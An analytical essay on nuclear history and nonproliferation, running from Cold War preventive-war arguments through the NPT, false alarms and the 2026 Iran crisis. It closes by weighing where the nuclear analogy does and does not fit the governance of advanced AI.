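Some people, including several American generals and the political scientist James Burnham, thought using force against the Soviet Union was justified. In 1947 Burnham recommended subverting the Soviet government and, if that failed, bombing its military targets. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to destroy the Soviet Union's atomic plants unless it accepted the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international authority over atomic energy.

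Bertrand Russell had considered this kind of coercion in 1945 and thought it second best. By November 1948 he was more insistent. A listener later recalled a speech in which Russell argued that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, that history showed that two such powers would fight sooner or later, and that their war would be far worse than either world war. According to the listener, Russell said the only way to prevent this war was for the United States to attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. At other times Russell wanted the United States only to threaten war. He told the BBC in 1959 that he had expected the Soviet Union to give way, but that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

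The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. According to his 1957 obituary in Life magazine, he thought that world government was inevitable because the world had become too small for independent nations, but that it could not come while Soviet communism ruled half the globe. He also thought that war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and that delay would only make it worse. In 1950 he said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The Soviet Union had already tested its bomb by then, so he was arguing for using a shrinking lead rather than a monopoly.

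These arguments are easier to judge with symbols. Let N be the number of people a war now would kill, L the number a later nuclear war would kill, p the chance that the later war happens if nobody attacks, and e the chance that attacking now prevents it. Attacking saves lives on average only if

e × p × L > N.

Suppose, for illustration, that N is 5 million and L is 200 million. Then e × p has to be more than 2.5 per cent. By this argument, someone who is certain the later war will come should attack even if the attack has only a one in 30 chance of preventing it. The argument isn't silly, but it makes it alarmingly easy to justify killing 5 million people on a guess about e and p.

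Russell and von Neumann seem to have overestimated p. The war has not happened in more than 75 years, which counts against people who thought it nearly certain but does not prove that it was unlikely, since an event with a one in three chance usually fails to happen. They also needed e to be reasonably large. A dozen bombs aimed at poorly known targets might have delayed the Soviet project by a few years. To stop it for good, the United States would have had to occupy the largest country in the world or attack it again whenever it started rebuilding, and every further attack would have added to N. A threat would have done much less harm if Stalin had believed it, but he does not seem to have been very frightened of the bomb, and he thought his large army could make up for not having one.

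The formula also leaves out who would die. An attack in 1948 would have killed mostly Soviet civilians, who had no say in their government's plans, to prevent a war that might never have come.

### A controller that did not know what it had

In 1946 nobody in the American government had a clear idea of how many bombs the country had, and Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. People who imagine a single controller usually assume, by contrast, that it knows its own strength.

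Zaidi and Dafoe put much of the blame on secrecy. Groves decided who saw which facts, and he could win an argument by saying his opponents didn't have them. Bush and Conant, who doubted his twenty-year estimate, could not challenge it effectively. The chiefs of the armed forces officially complained that Groves was keeping intelligence from them. Yet he supported publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had worked, because he believed it would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

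Any holder of a dangerous technology must keep secrets to stop others from getting it, but secrecy prevents the holder's own staff from correcting one another. The United States kept its war planners ignorant of its stockpile while Soviet spies were sending home information about the bomb itself.

Zaidi and Dafoe also found that international control had many supporters who did not much believe in it. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy away from Congress. Baruch and his team preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions. Others liked negotiations because voters did and because they could blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Such people were often powerful, so the scheme depended on them, but they dropped it as soon as it ran into trouble. More encouragingly, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, argued for international control just before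 he retired. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that reformers look for officials who are about to leave office and have little to lose.

Scientists had a mixed record. They wrote most of the best plan and predicted Soviet progress better than Groves did. But Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after one meeting, and the scientists were unprepared when he appointed Baruch. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that experts should be at the centre of such decisions and should put more effort into understanding politics.

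They describe the whole episode as "muddling through". Short-term aims, personal rivalries and poor information shaped American policy more than any strategy did. Still, they do not think a better-organised government would have secured an agreement. An agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, two sides of equal military strength, or leaders who worried much more about an arms race decades ahead.

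### Would a lasting American monopoly have kept the peace?

Some people see these years as a missed opportunity. They argue that if the United States had stopped everyone else from getting the bomb, the world would have had an atomic peace instead of a Cold War. They have a point about nuclear war, since two countries can't destroy each other with atomic bombs if only one has any. By 1959 the superpowers had more than 10,000.

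But the Soviet Union was only the first country the United States would have had to stop. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. To keep its monopoly for even twenty years, the United States would have had to coerce two allies as well as two enemies, and keep coercing them as the necessary knowledge spread. If the Soviet Union had refused to submit, the United States would first have had to fight a war that killed millions.

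Ordinary wars would probably have continued too, as they did between 1945 and 1949 in Greece, China, Indochina and Indonesia. A sole owner might also use the bomb more readily, since nobody could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The only two atomic attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, took place when only one country had the bomb. This is weak evidence, because both came at the end of a world war and the United States made no more such attacks in the following four years, but it does count against the idea that a monopoly is inherently peaceful. An enforced monopoly might well have reduced the danger of a large nuclear war, but there is very little evidence that it would have brought lasting peace.

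Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is close to a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore give less weight to how it ended than to how people behaved along the way, for example what they did with new information. Reasoning about how history might have gone differently works best for small changes. Historians know who advised Truman in 1948 and what those advisers feared, so they can say something useful about how he might have reacted to an accurate report on the Soviet bomb. But they would have to guess at forty years of presidents, rebellions and inventions to describe 1990 in a world where the United States had policed every reactor since 1949.

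Hindsight also distorts the comparison, because knowing that the world survived the Cold War makes it look safer than it may have been. If the chance of nuclear war was one in three, a fair comparison would set the imagined monopoly against all the ways the Cold War could have gone, including the third that ended in disaster. People who imagine a perfectly enforced monopoly make the opposite mistake. They assume that the United States could have found and stopped the Soviet project, which it did not manage to do in the four years when it had the best chance.

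## How well has keeping nuclear weapons from most states worked?

After 1949 nobody had a monopoly on the bomb, but governments could still try to keep the number of nuclear states small. In March 1963 four states had the bomb: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* quotes President Kennedy as "haunted" by the thought of ten nuclear states by 1970. He also feared 15 or 20 by 1975 if talks on a nuclear test ban failed, according to Realtime1960s, a website that retells the news of that decade. More than sixty years later, nine states have nuclear weapons.

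### The bargain and how states enforce it

Most of the effort to limit the number of nuclear-armed states rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give anyone the bomb or help anyone else build it. All other members promise not to acquire one, and in return they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology. Every member also promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The treaty therefore lets members share the peaceful technology but leaves the weapons with five states, rather than with a single controller.

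The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the promises by bookkeeping. Each non-nuclear member declares its uranium and plutonium. Inspectors then weigh samples, seal containers, install cameras and compare the totals with what each plant should have produced. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb, as enough for one bomb if the uranium is highly enriched. These checks can't detect material that a country never declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. The IAEA has since asked members to accept wider inspections, but they can refuse.

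If a country breaks the rules, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can then impose binding penalties, but only if nine members vote in favour and no permanent member vetoes them (ABP Live, *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*, 2026). The permanent members are the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Baruch had wanted to abolish the veto in such cases.

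Export controls make the bomb harder to build. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may not sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless the IAEA can monitor the material. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporters agreed on stricter rules in response. The stricter rules still had gaps. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor in the 1970s, and his network later sold equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

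Other measures aim to make governments less interested in nuclear weapons. The United States promises to defend allies such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, which gives them less reason to want their own. Sanctions make a weapons programme more expensive. Sabotage and bombing can delay one, with mixed results. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq built a larger and better hidden programme. Syria does not seem to have restarted its programme after Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007.

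### Who stopped, and who didn't

About thirty states have explored nuclear weapons, and ten have built them. Nine of those still have them. The tenth, South Africa, made six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited thousands of warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, and had sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996. Moscow had kept the launch codes, so these three states gave up weapons they could not easily have used.

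Many other states stopped earlier. The table gives some of the better documented cases, with a rough judgement of the main reason.

| State | What it gave up | What seems to have mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Bomb research, in the 1960s | Cost, public opposition and an expectation of American help |
| South Korea | A secret programme, in the 1970s | American threats to end the alliance |
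| Taiwan | Secret work, in the 1970s and again in 1988 | American pressure |
| Argentina and Brazil | Rival enrichment programmes, around 1990 | Civilian rule and an agreement to inspect each other |
| Iraq | A large secret programme, after 1991 | Defeat in war, then intrusive inspections |
| Libya | Centrifuges and a bomb design, in 2003 | Sanctions, an intercepted shipment and a deal |

Five states have joined the nuclear powers since Kennedy spoke. China tested a bomb in 1964, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed it. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It is the only country to have joined as a non-nuclear state and then built a bomb.

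Most of the treaty's 190 or so members never wanted a bomb, so having only one failure among them is less impressive than it sounds. Kennedy's forecast isn't a very good yardstick either, because officials at the time tended to count the countries that could build a bomb, including many that had no wish to. The fairest comparison is probably with the thirty or so countries that showed some interest. About two thirds of them stopped, some before the treaty existed.

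### Choice, alliance or coercion?

Political scientists disagree about why states pursue or abandon nuclear weapons. Scott Sagan distinguishes three explanations: states seek the bomb because an enemy threatens them, because powerful groups at home want it, or because it brings prestige. Each suggests a different reason for stopping. Argentina and Brazil fit the domestic explanation fairly well, since their new civilian governments had little use for the armed forces' nuclear projects. South Africa fits both the security and domestic explanations, because the threat on its borders was fading and its white government was about to lose power.

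Alliance and coercion are hard to separate. The United States could stop South Korea from building nuclear weapons because it was protecting the country and could threaten to leave. North Korea had much less to lose, and decades of sanctions have not made it disarm. Nicholas Miller argues that sanctions are more effective than they look, because a state that depends on American trade and protection may expect the penalty and never start a weapons program. The states that start anyway are the ones that sanctions hurt least, so a count of imposed sanctions leaves out the states that the threat deterred.

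Many governments therefore seem to have held back by choice, and several more because allies they depended on pressed them to. Coercion of determined enemies has a poor record short of war. The treaty helped in all three kinds of case by giving governments a way to show their neighbours that they had stopped. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, credits it with a central part in preventing proliferation, though nobody can say how many of these governments would have held back without it.

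The experiences of Ukraine and Libya may discourage other states from giving up nuclear weapons or programmes. In 1994, when Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads on its territory, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. Neither case proves that a bomb would have helped, since Ukraine would have had great difficulty keeping its warheads and Gaddafi was years from having any, but a worried government may well conclude that it would have.

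### Several holders and no controller

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and several of them are enemies. They can sometimes stop other states from getting these weapons, but none can make the other eight disarm. The nuclear order therefore has no single controller, although people sometimes cite it as a precedent for a benevolent one.

Mutual deterrence restrains the nuclear-armed states. Each expects that if it attacks another, enough of the victim's weapons will survive to inflict unbearable damage in return. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. About 50 would survive, enough to ruin 50 cities. If the country had only ten, there would be a 60 per cent chance that none survived. The larger powers hide missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers so that enough will survive an attack. Deterrence can work without benevolence,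 but each side has to care about its own survival and know who attacked it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to have depended on rivalry between the superpowers. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, but it helped write the treaty a few years after the Cuban missile crisis.

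When several states hold the weapons, enforcement also depends on their agreement. Russia and China voted for UN sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, and those sanctions contributed to a 2015 deal that limited Iran's uranium enrichment. In September 2026 both voted against even reporting Iran to the Security Council. A single controller could have acted without their agreement, whether or not it was right about Iran.

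Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that a slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more peaceful, because even weak states could then deter attackers. Scott Sagan replied that armed forces make mistakes, and that new nuclear states might have worse safeguards against them. Going from nine nuclear states to twenty would also raise the number of pairs that could fight a nuclear war from 36 to 190. Most pairs have no quarrel, but each additional nuclear state creates more chances for a false alarm to start a war.

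### How much of it was luck?

There have been several such alarms. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some crew members' accounts, the exhausted captain wanted to use it, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system.

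In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. In January 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's aides opened the case he could use to order a nuclear strike. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message never reached the operators.

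These episodes could also be evidence that the checks worked. In 1979 officers checked other sensors within minutes and found no sign of an attack. Petrov's superiors might have waited for ground radar whatever he told them. But Arkhipov was on that particular submarine by chance.

Nobody can tell from the 77 years without nuclear war since 1949 how lucky the world has been. If the risk were 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would be about 93 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would be about 46 per cent, and at 3 per cent about 10 per cent. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as under one of 1 per cent. Over the next century, the chance of nuclear war would be about 10 per cent at the lower of those two risks and about 63 per cent at the higher.

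*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike can make governments quick to launch their weapons in a crisis. The Soviet Union responded to that fear partly by building a "dead hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) describes gentler remedies, such as agreements to announce missile launches in advance and round-the-clock centres that pass urgent messages between capitals. On September 11th 2001 one of these centres helped to reassure the Kremlin that American forces were not preparing to attack Russia. China has a launch-notification agreement with Russia but not with the United States.

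### Is it fair that five states keep the bomb?

The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, at least for now, and forbids them to everyone else. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh, defending his country's 1998 tests, called this "nuclear apartheid". The five can reply that they promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but that promise is more than half a century old. In 1995 the members also extended the treaty indefinitely, which took away some of the leverage that those without nuclear weapons had over the five.

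Defenders of the treaty point out that a country without nuclear weapons gains a lot when its neighbours don't have them either. If Brazil had refused to sign because the treaty was unfair, Argentina would have had to worry about a Brazilian bomb, and the United States would have been no closer to giving up its own weapons. The world's stock of warheads has also fallen by more than four fifths since the 1980s, to about 12,000. On this view, the alternative to five privileged states was many more states with nuclear weapons, because nobody knew how to eliminate the weapons altogether.

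This is a good reason for a non-nuclear state to stay in the treaty, but it doesn't justify the five nuclear states doing so little to disarm. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says that the major nuclear powers have made no progress on disarmament for more than 15 years and are all improving their arsenals. Their conduct at the treaty's latest review conference, in New York in April and May 2026, supports this criticism. The United States, Russia and China publicly criticised one another's arsenals. Yet all five worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft agreement, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

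The deleted passages appear in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). They described disarmament as urgent, called for a successor to the last American-Russian arms treaty, and stated that extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Even the weakened draft failed, mainly because the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons and Iran refused to accept it. This was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement. Afterwards Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that it was wrong to assume other states would keep their side of the bargain if the nuclear powers did not.

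### Arms control in 2026

New START, the treaty that the draft had wanted to replace, was the last one limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the treaty expired on February 5th. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the limits informally. NTI, an American organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers, warns that each side will now know less about the other's forces and may plan for the worst.

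The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19th. They agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks but, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals. President Trump had told Fox News that morning that a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons, though he admitted deep cuts would be hard for him. Ten might be enough to deter an attacker who couldn't find them.

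Iran, a member of the treaty, has been the system's hardest test this year. It has always denied wanting a bomb, but the IAEA and Western governments believe that it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile* (2025). By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. By the IAEA's yardstick, that is enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Little further enrichment would be needed, because most of the other uranium has already been removed. Each kilogram of uranium-235 comes with about 140 kilograms of other uranium in natural uranium, less than 0.7 kilograms at 60 per cent enrichment, and 0.1 kilograms at the 90 per cent that weapons usually need.

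On June 12th 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. On February 28th 2026 the two countries began a war with Iran that is still unresolved, and they hit nuclear sites again. Infokava's *Iran in Doha* (2026) reports that Qatar and Pakistan brokered a deal in June that fell apart within weeks. In early December Iran was still refusing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and the United States was still blockading Iranian ports, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Trump said renewed Israeli strikes would "make sense".

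The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants. In October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). If the attacks were meant to delay an Iranian bomb, they may have succeeded so far.

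But the attacks also ended most of the inspections. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that by November 2026 they could not say where the 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium were or what state they were in, and that Iran was arguing it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of American attack. About 42 kilograms, which would fit in the boot of a car, would be enough for one bomb. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on September 9th, by 23 votes to three, but The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that Russia and China can veto any penalty there. So the countries that wanted to stop Iran damaged its known plants but lost track of material that it could use in a hidden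 one.

The war has also weakened the case for staying in the treaty. Iran was a member with inspectors in its plants, and it was bombed by two nuclear-armed states, one of which has never signed. North Korea left, built the bomb, and has not been attacked. Iran's defenders stress this contrast, but it leaves out the uranium that Iran had enriched far beyond what a power station needs and the questions it had not answered. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iran's parliament was discussing in November whether to leave. To do so, Iran would have to give three months' notice and name the extraordinary events that had endangered its supreme interests, which could include the bombing.

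## Where does the nuclear analogy hold for AI, and where does it fail?

Governments have kept nuclear weapons from most of the world for eighty years, so people who worry about AI often treat the bomb as their best precedent. They draw at least four conclusions from it: that the state should own the most powerful AI, that dangerous people and countries should not have it, that rival powers can deter one another from misusing it, and that nobody should build it. A similarity between AI and the bomb could support one of these conclusions and undermine another.

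### One comparison, many conclusions

Much of this year's debate goes back to a sentence by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the most powerful AI systems may at some point, perhaps soon, look less like aircraft or cars and "more like weaponizable nuclear materials". For now he prefers to compare AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, and he wants rules like those for aircraft, under which outside experts would test each powerful model and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. He thought AI that resembled nuclear material might need stricter rules, but he did not propose any.

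Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, is less careful with the comparison. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, he reports Amodei's sentence accurately, then writes as if Amodei thought AI was already that dangerous. He points out that no country lets a private company own nuclear weapons, and concludes that governments should own the most powerful AI too. He suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, which he admits sounds outlandish. The company may be worth nearly a trillion dollars, several times the EU's annual budget, and the purchase would leave OpenAI, Google and every Chinese laboratory with their present owners.

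Amodei has used the nuclear analogy to argue for denying adversaries access to advanced chips. The Irish Times (2026) reports that he compared American plans to sell these chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In his June essay he wants democracies to share chips and chip-making machines with one another and withhold them from adversaries.

Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, calls for the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, doubts that AI will be as stable. He notes that rivals who face the same choice repeatedly can learn to cooperate, even if each would gain by cheating once. The AI race reminds him more of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and have no second round in which to learn if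 neither does.

The case for prohibition rests on the dangers of an arms race. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* notes that the bomb gave the United States great influence but started a race that brought the country closer to destruction than ever before. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* goes further and argues that a government that meant to protect its citizens would stop the development of superintelligence now.

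The American government has drawn the opposite lesson. An executive order of November 2025 compared its AI programme, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The historian Adam Tooze, writing for the Chinese news site Caixin, objects that the comparison is meant to reassure people as well as hurry them, and that it makes the present situation look more orderly than it is.

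Some critics think Amodei has a commercial motive. On the day his essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made a similar charge in September. Rules that require expensive tests would probably favour companies that can already afford them. That is a good reason to let somebody else write the rules, but it doesn't affect whether AI resembles nuclear material.

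### Bombs, pathogens and models

The table compares nuclear weapons and advanced AI, with dangerous pathogens as a third case. The last column shows which of the four conclusions AI's position in that row affects, and how.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens | Advanced AI | Conclusions it helps or hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Partial: DNA synthesis, samples, skilled staff | Advanced chips, mainly for building the best models | Helps denying access at first, less each year |
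| Ease of detection | Good for large plants, poor for small ones | Poor: a weapons laboratory looks much like a medical one | Good for large data centres, poor for what they compute | Hurts deterrence and prohibition |
| Ease of copying | Hard: every bomb needs new material | Easy: a pathogen copies itself | Very easy: a finished model is a file | Hurts denying access |
| Peaceful uses | Few, and fairly easy to separate | Many, and hard to separate | Very many, often from the same model | Hurts prohibition |
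| Who builds it | States | States, universities, companies, a few terrorists | Mostly private companies | Strengthens the motive for state ownership but makes it harder to arrange |
| Has anyone shown the danger? | Yes, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Yes for natural plagues, not for an engineered pandemic | Partly: serious hacking, no mass deaths | Hurts prohibition most |
| Is defence possible? | Barely, against a large attack | Sometimes, but slowly | Often for software, less clearly for weapons that AI helps design | Good defences weaken the case for denying access, and poor ones strengthen it |
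| Can it act by itself? | No | It spreads and mutates but has no plans | Increasingly | Helps prohibition, hurts ownership and deterrence |

In most of these rows, AI is more like a pathogen than a bomb, and the record of controlling pathogens is discouraging for anyone who wants strict control. Most countries have joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale for years. Nobody has seriously tried to give one country a monopoly on microbiology, because every country's hospitals need it.

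Poor detection is particularly bad for deterrence because each side has to know roughly what the other can do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore both expect to win the same war. One might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* warns that people who equate AI with a nuclear attack may repeat the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

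AI has many peaceful uses, so banning it would mean giving up a lot. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) notes that nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, so a country can manage without nuclear technology. Giving up AI would deprive it of a tool that most of its industries could use. A ban on superintelligence alone would take away less today, but people would still lose any cures and inventions it might have produced.

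### The shrinking chokepoint

To deny people a technology, a government has to control something they need to make it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear non-proliferation was enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, and notes that enforcement still involved decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation.

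The AI Frontiers article argues that AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips into China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better methods get more out of each chip. On this view, export controls delay rivals, but the government that imposes them still has to decide how to use that time.

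Sastry and colleagues offer a reasonable defense of chip controls, which Hatz reports in a review of research on the nuclear analogy. They argue that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. They concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of a finished model's weights. Baker, whom Hatz also covers, thinks verifying an AI treaty could be about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

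Whether chips are a good enough chokepoint depends on what a government wants to prevent. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, separates two aims. A policy with a "frontier target" concerns the best AI at any given time, which gets more expensive to build. A policy with a "fixed-capability target" concerns one particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, and that ability gets cheaper to build. Toner accepts that terrorists will try to misuse AI and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she thinks trying to keep a fixed capability from them indefinitely would fail, and would require increasingly intrusive policing as it failed.

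She asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less uranium and less enrichment every year. Governments could watch the mines and enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. If the amount needed started at the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 and fell sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate the cost of a given level of AI does, about 3 grams would be enough after five years. Soil typically holds about 3 grams of uranium per tonne, of which 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, so the top metre of a garden ten metres square would contain roughly enough for a bomb.

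According to Toner, AI that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that if terrorists who want chemical, biological or nuclear weapons run a model on their own machines, nobody can see what they ask it or enforce its safeguards. Inspections modelled on nuclear ones are therefore no longer sufficient.

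Toner would rather prepare during the months or years before a dangerous capability spreads, a period she calls an adaptation buffer. Governments could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and pay for broad vaccines. She says she is not an expert in biosecurity and offers these only as a sketch. She is happy for companies to keep their best models private for a while, because that lengthens the buffer.

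Toner's proposal works only if people can adapt before the buffer runs out. In hacking, open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones this summer. A determined government could probably buy a lot of masks in that time, but scientists have been looking for a universal flu vaccine for decades. She concedes that the buffers may be too short, and she wouldn't much like humanity's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years.

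Advocates of non-proliferation have two replies to Toner. The first is that defenders will always have better AI than terrorists and can use it to stop attacks planned with older models. Toner thinks this will sometimes work but still requires preparation. It is least reassuring where attackers have the advantage, as Amodei thinks they do in biology. The second reply is that many advocates only want to delay the spread of dangerous models by a year or two. Toner says she has little quarrel with them but thinks they should say this in public, where they usually seem to be proposing a permanent regime. She reads *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, as calling for a permanent one, so she does disagree with them.

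Toner exempts controls on frontier AI from her argument. She thinks chip controls could limit how many organisations can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but calls them useless for stopping somebody from putting eight chips in a basement. The comparison with uranium therefore works fairly well for controlling who builds the strongest AI, but badly for controlling who eventually gets AI with any given ability.

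Having AI is also a matter of degree, as the AI Frontiers article stresses. One old atomic bomb makes a country a nuclear power, and other countries treat it as one, but one old AI model gains a country very little because the value of AI depends on how well it performs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could define a nuclear power as a country that had exploded a device by a certain date. Governments that wanted a similar treaty for AI would have to agree on how good a model must be to count, and update the definition as models improved.

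### Presidents and chief executives

Rebecca Gibbons, the most even-handed of the recent critics, thinks the analogy is useful for drawing attention to how much power one person can hold (*The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. The heads of AI companies can't kill millions of people in half an hour, but they decide when to release models that other people might use to cause great harm. The public has noticed in both cases. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and some members of Congress have proposed limiting it. Gibbons quotes a former colleague of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling another colleague that Altman was not the man to "have his finger on the button".

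Gibbons thinks the analogy fails here because voters choose the president, while the heads of AI companies answer to investors. Congress can also impeach a president, the cabinet can begin to remove one under the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an illegal order. She concludes that the public needs laws that bind every AI company and should not rely on the companies' goodwill.

The president is more accountable than Altman, but Altman may be easier to stop. Impeachment takes weeks at best and a nuclear launch takes minutes, so only officers refusing to carry it out could stop a launch order in time. A company usually plans a release for months, and the Commerce Department showed in June that it can cut off a model within hours.

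Gibbons's other objection concerns what the Pentagon calls "surety", which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Armed forces almost never let anyone else near their warheads, while AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. Gibbons argues that if AI threatens human survival, companies should guard it as carefully as governments guard warheads, but she isn't sure they can.

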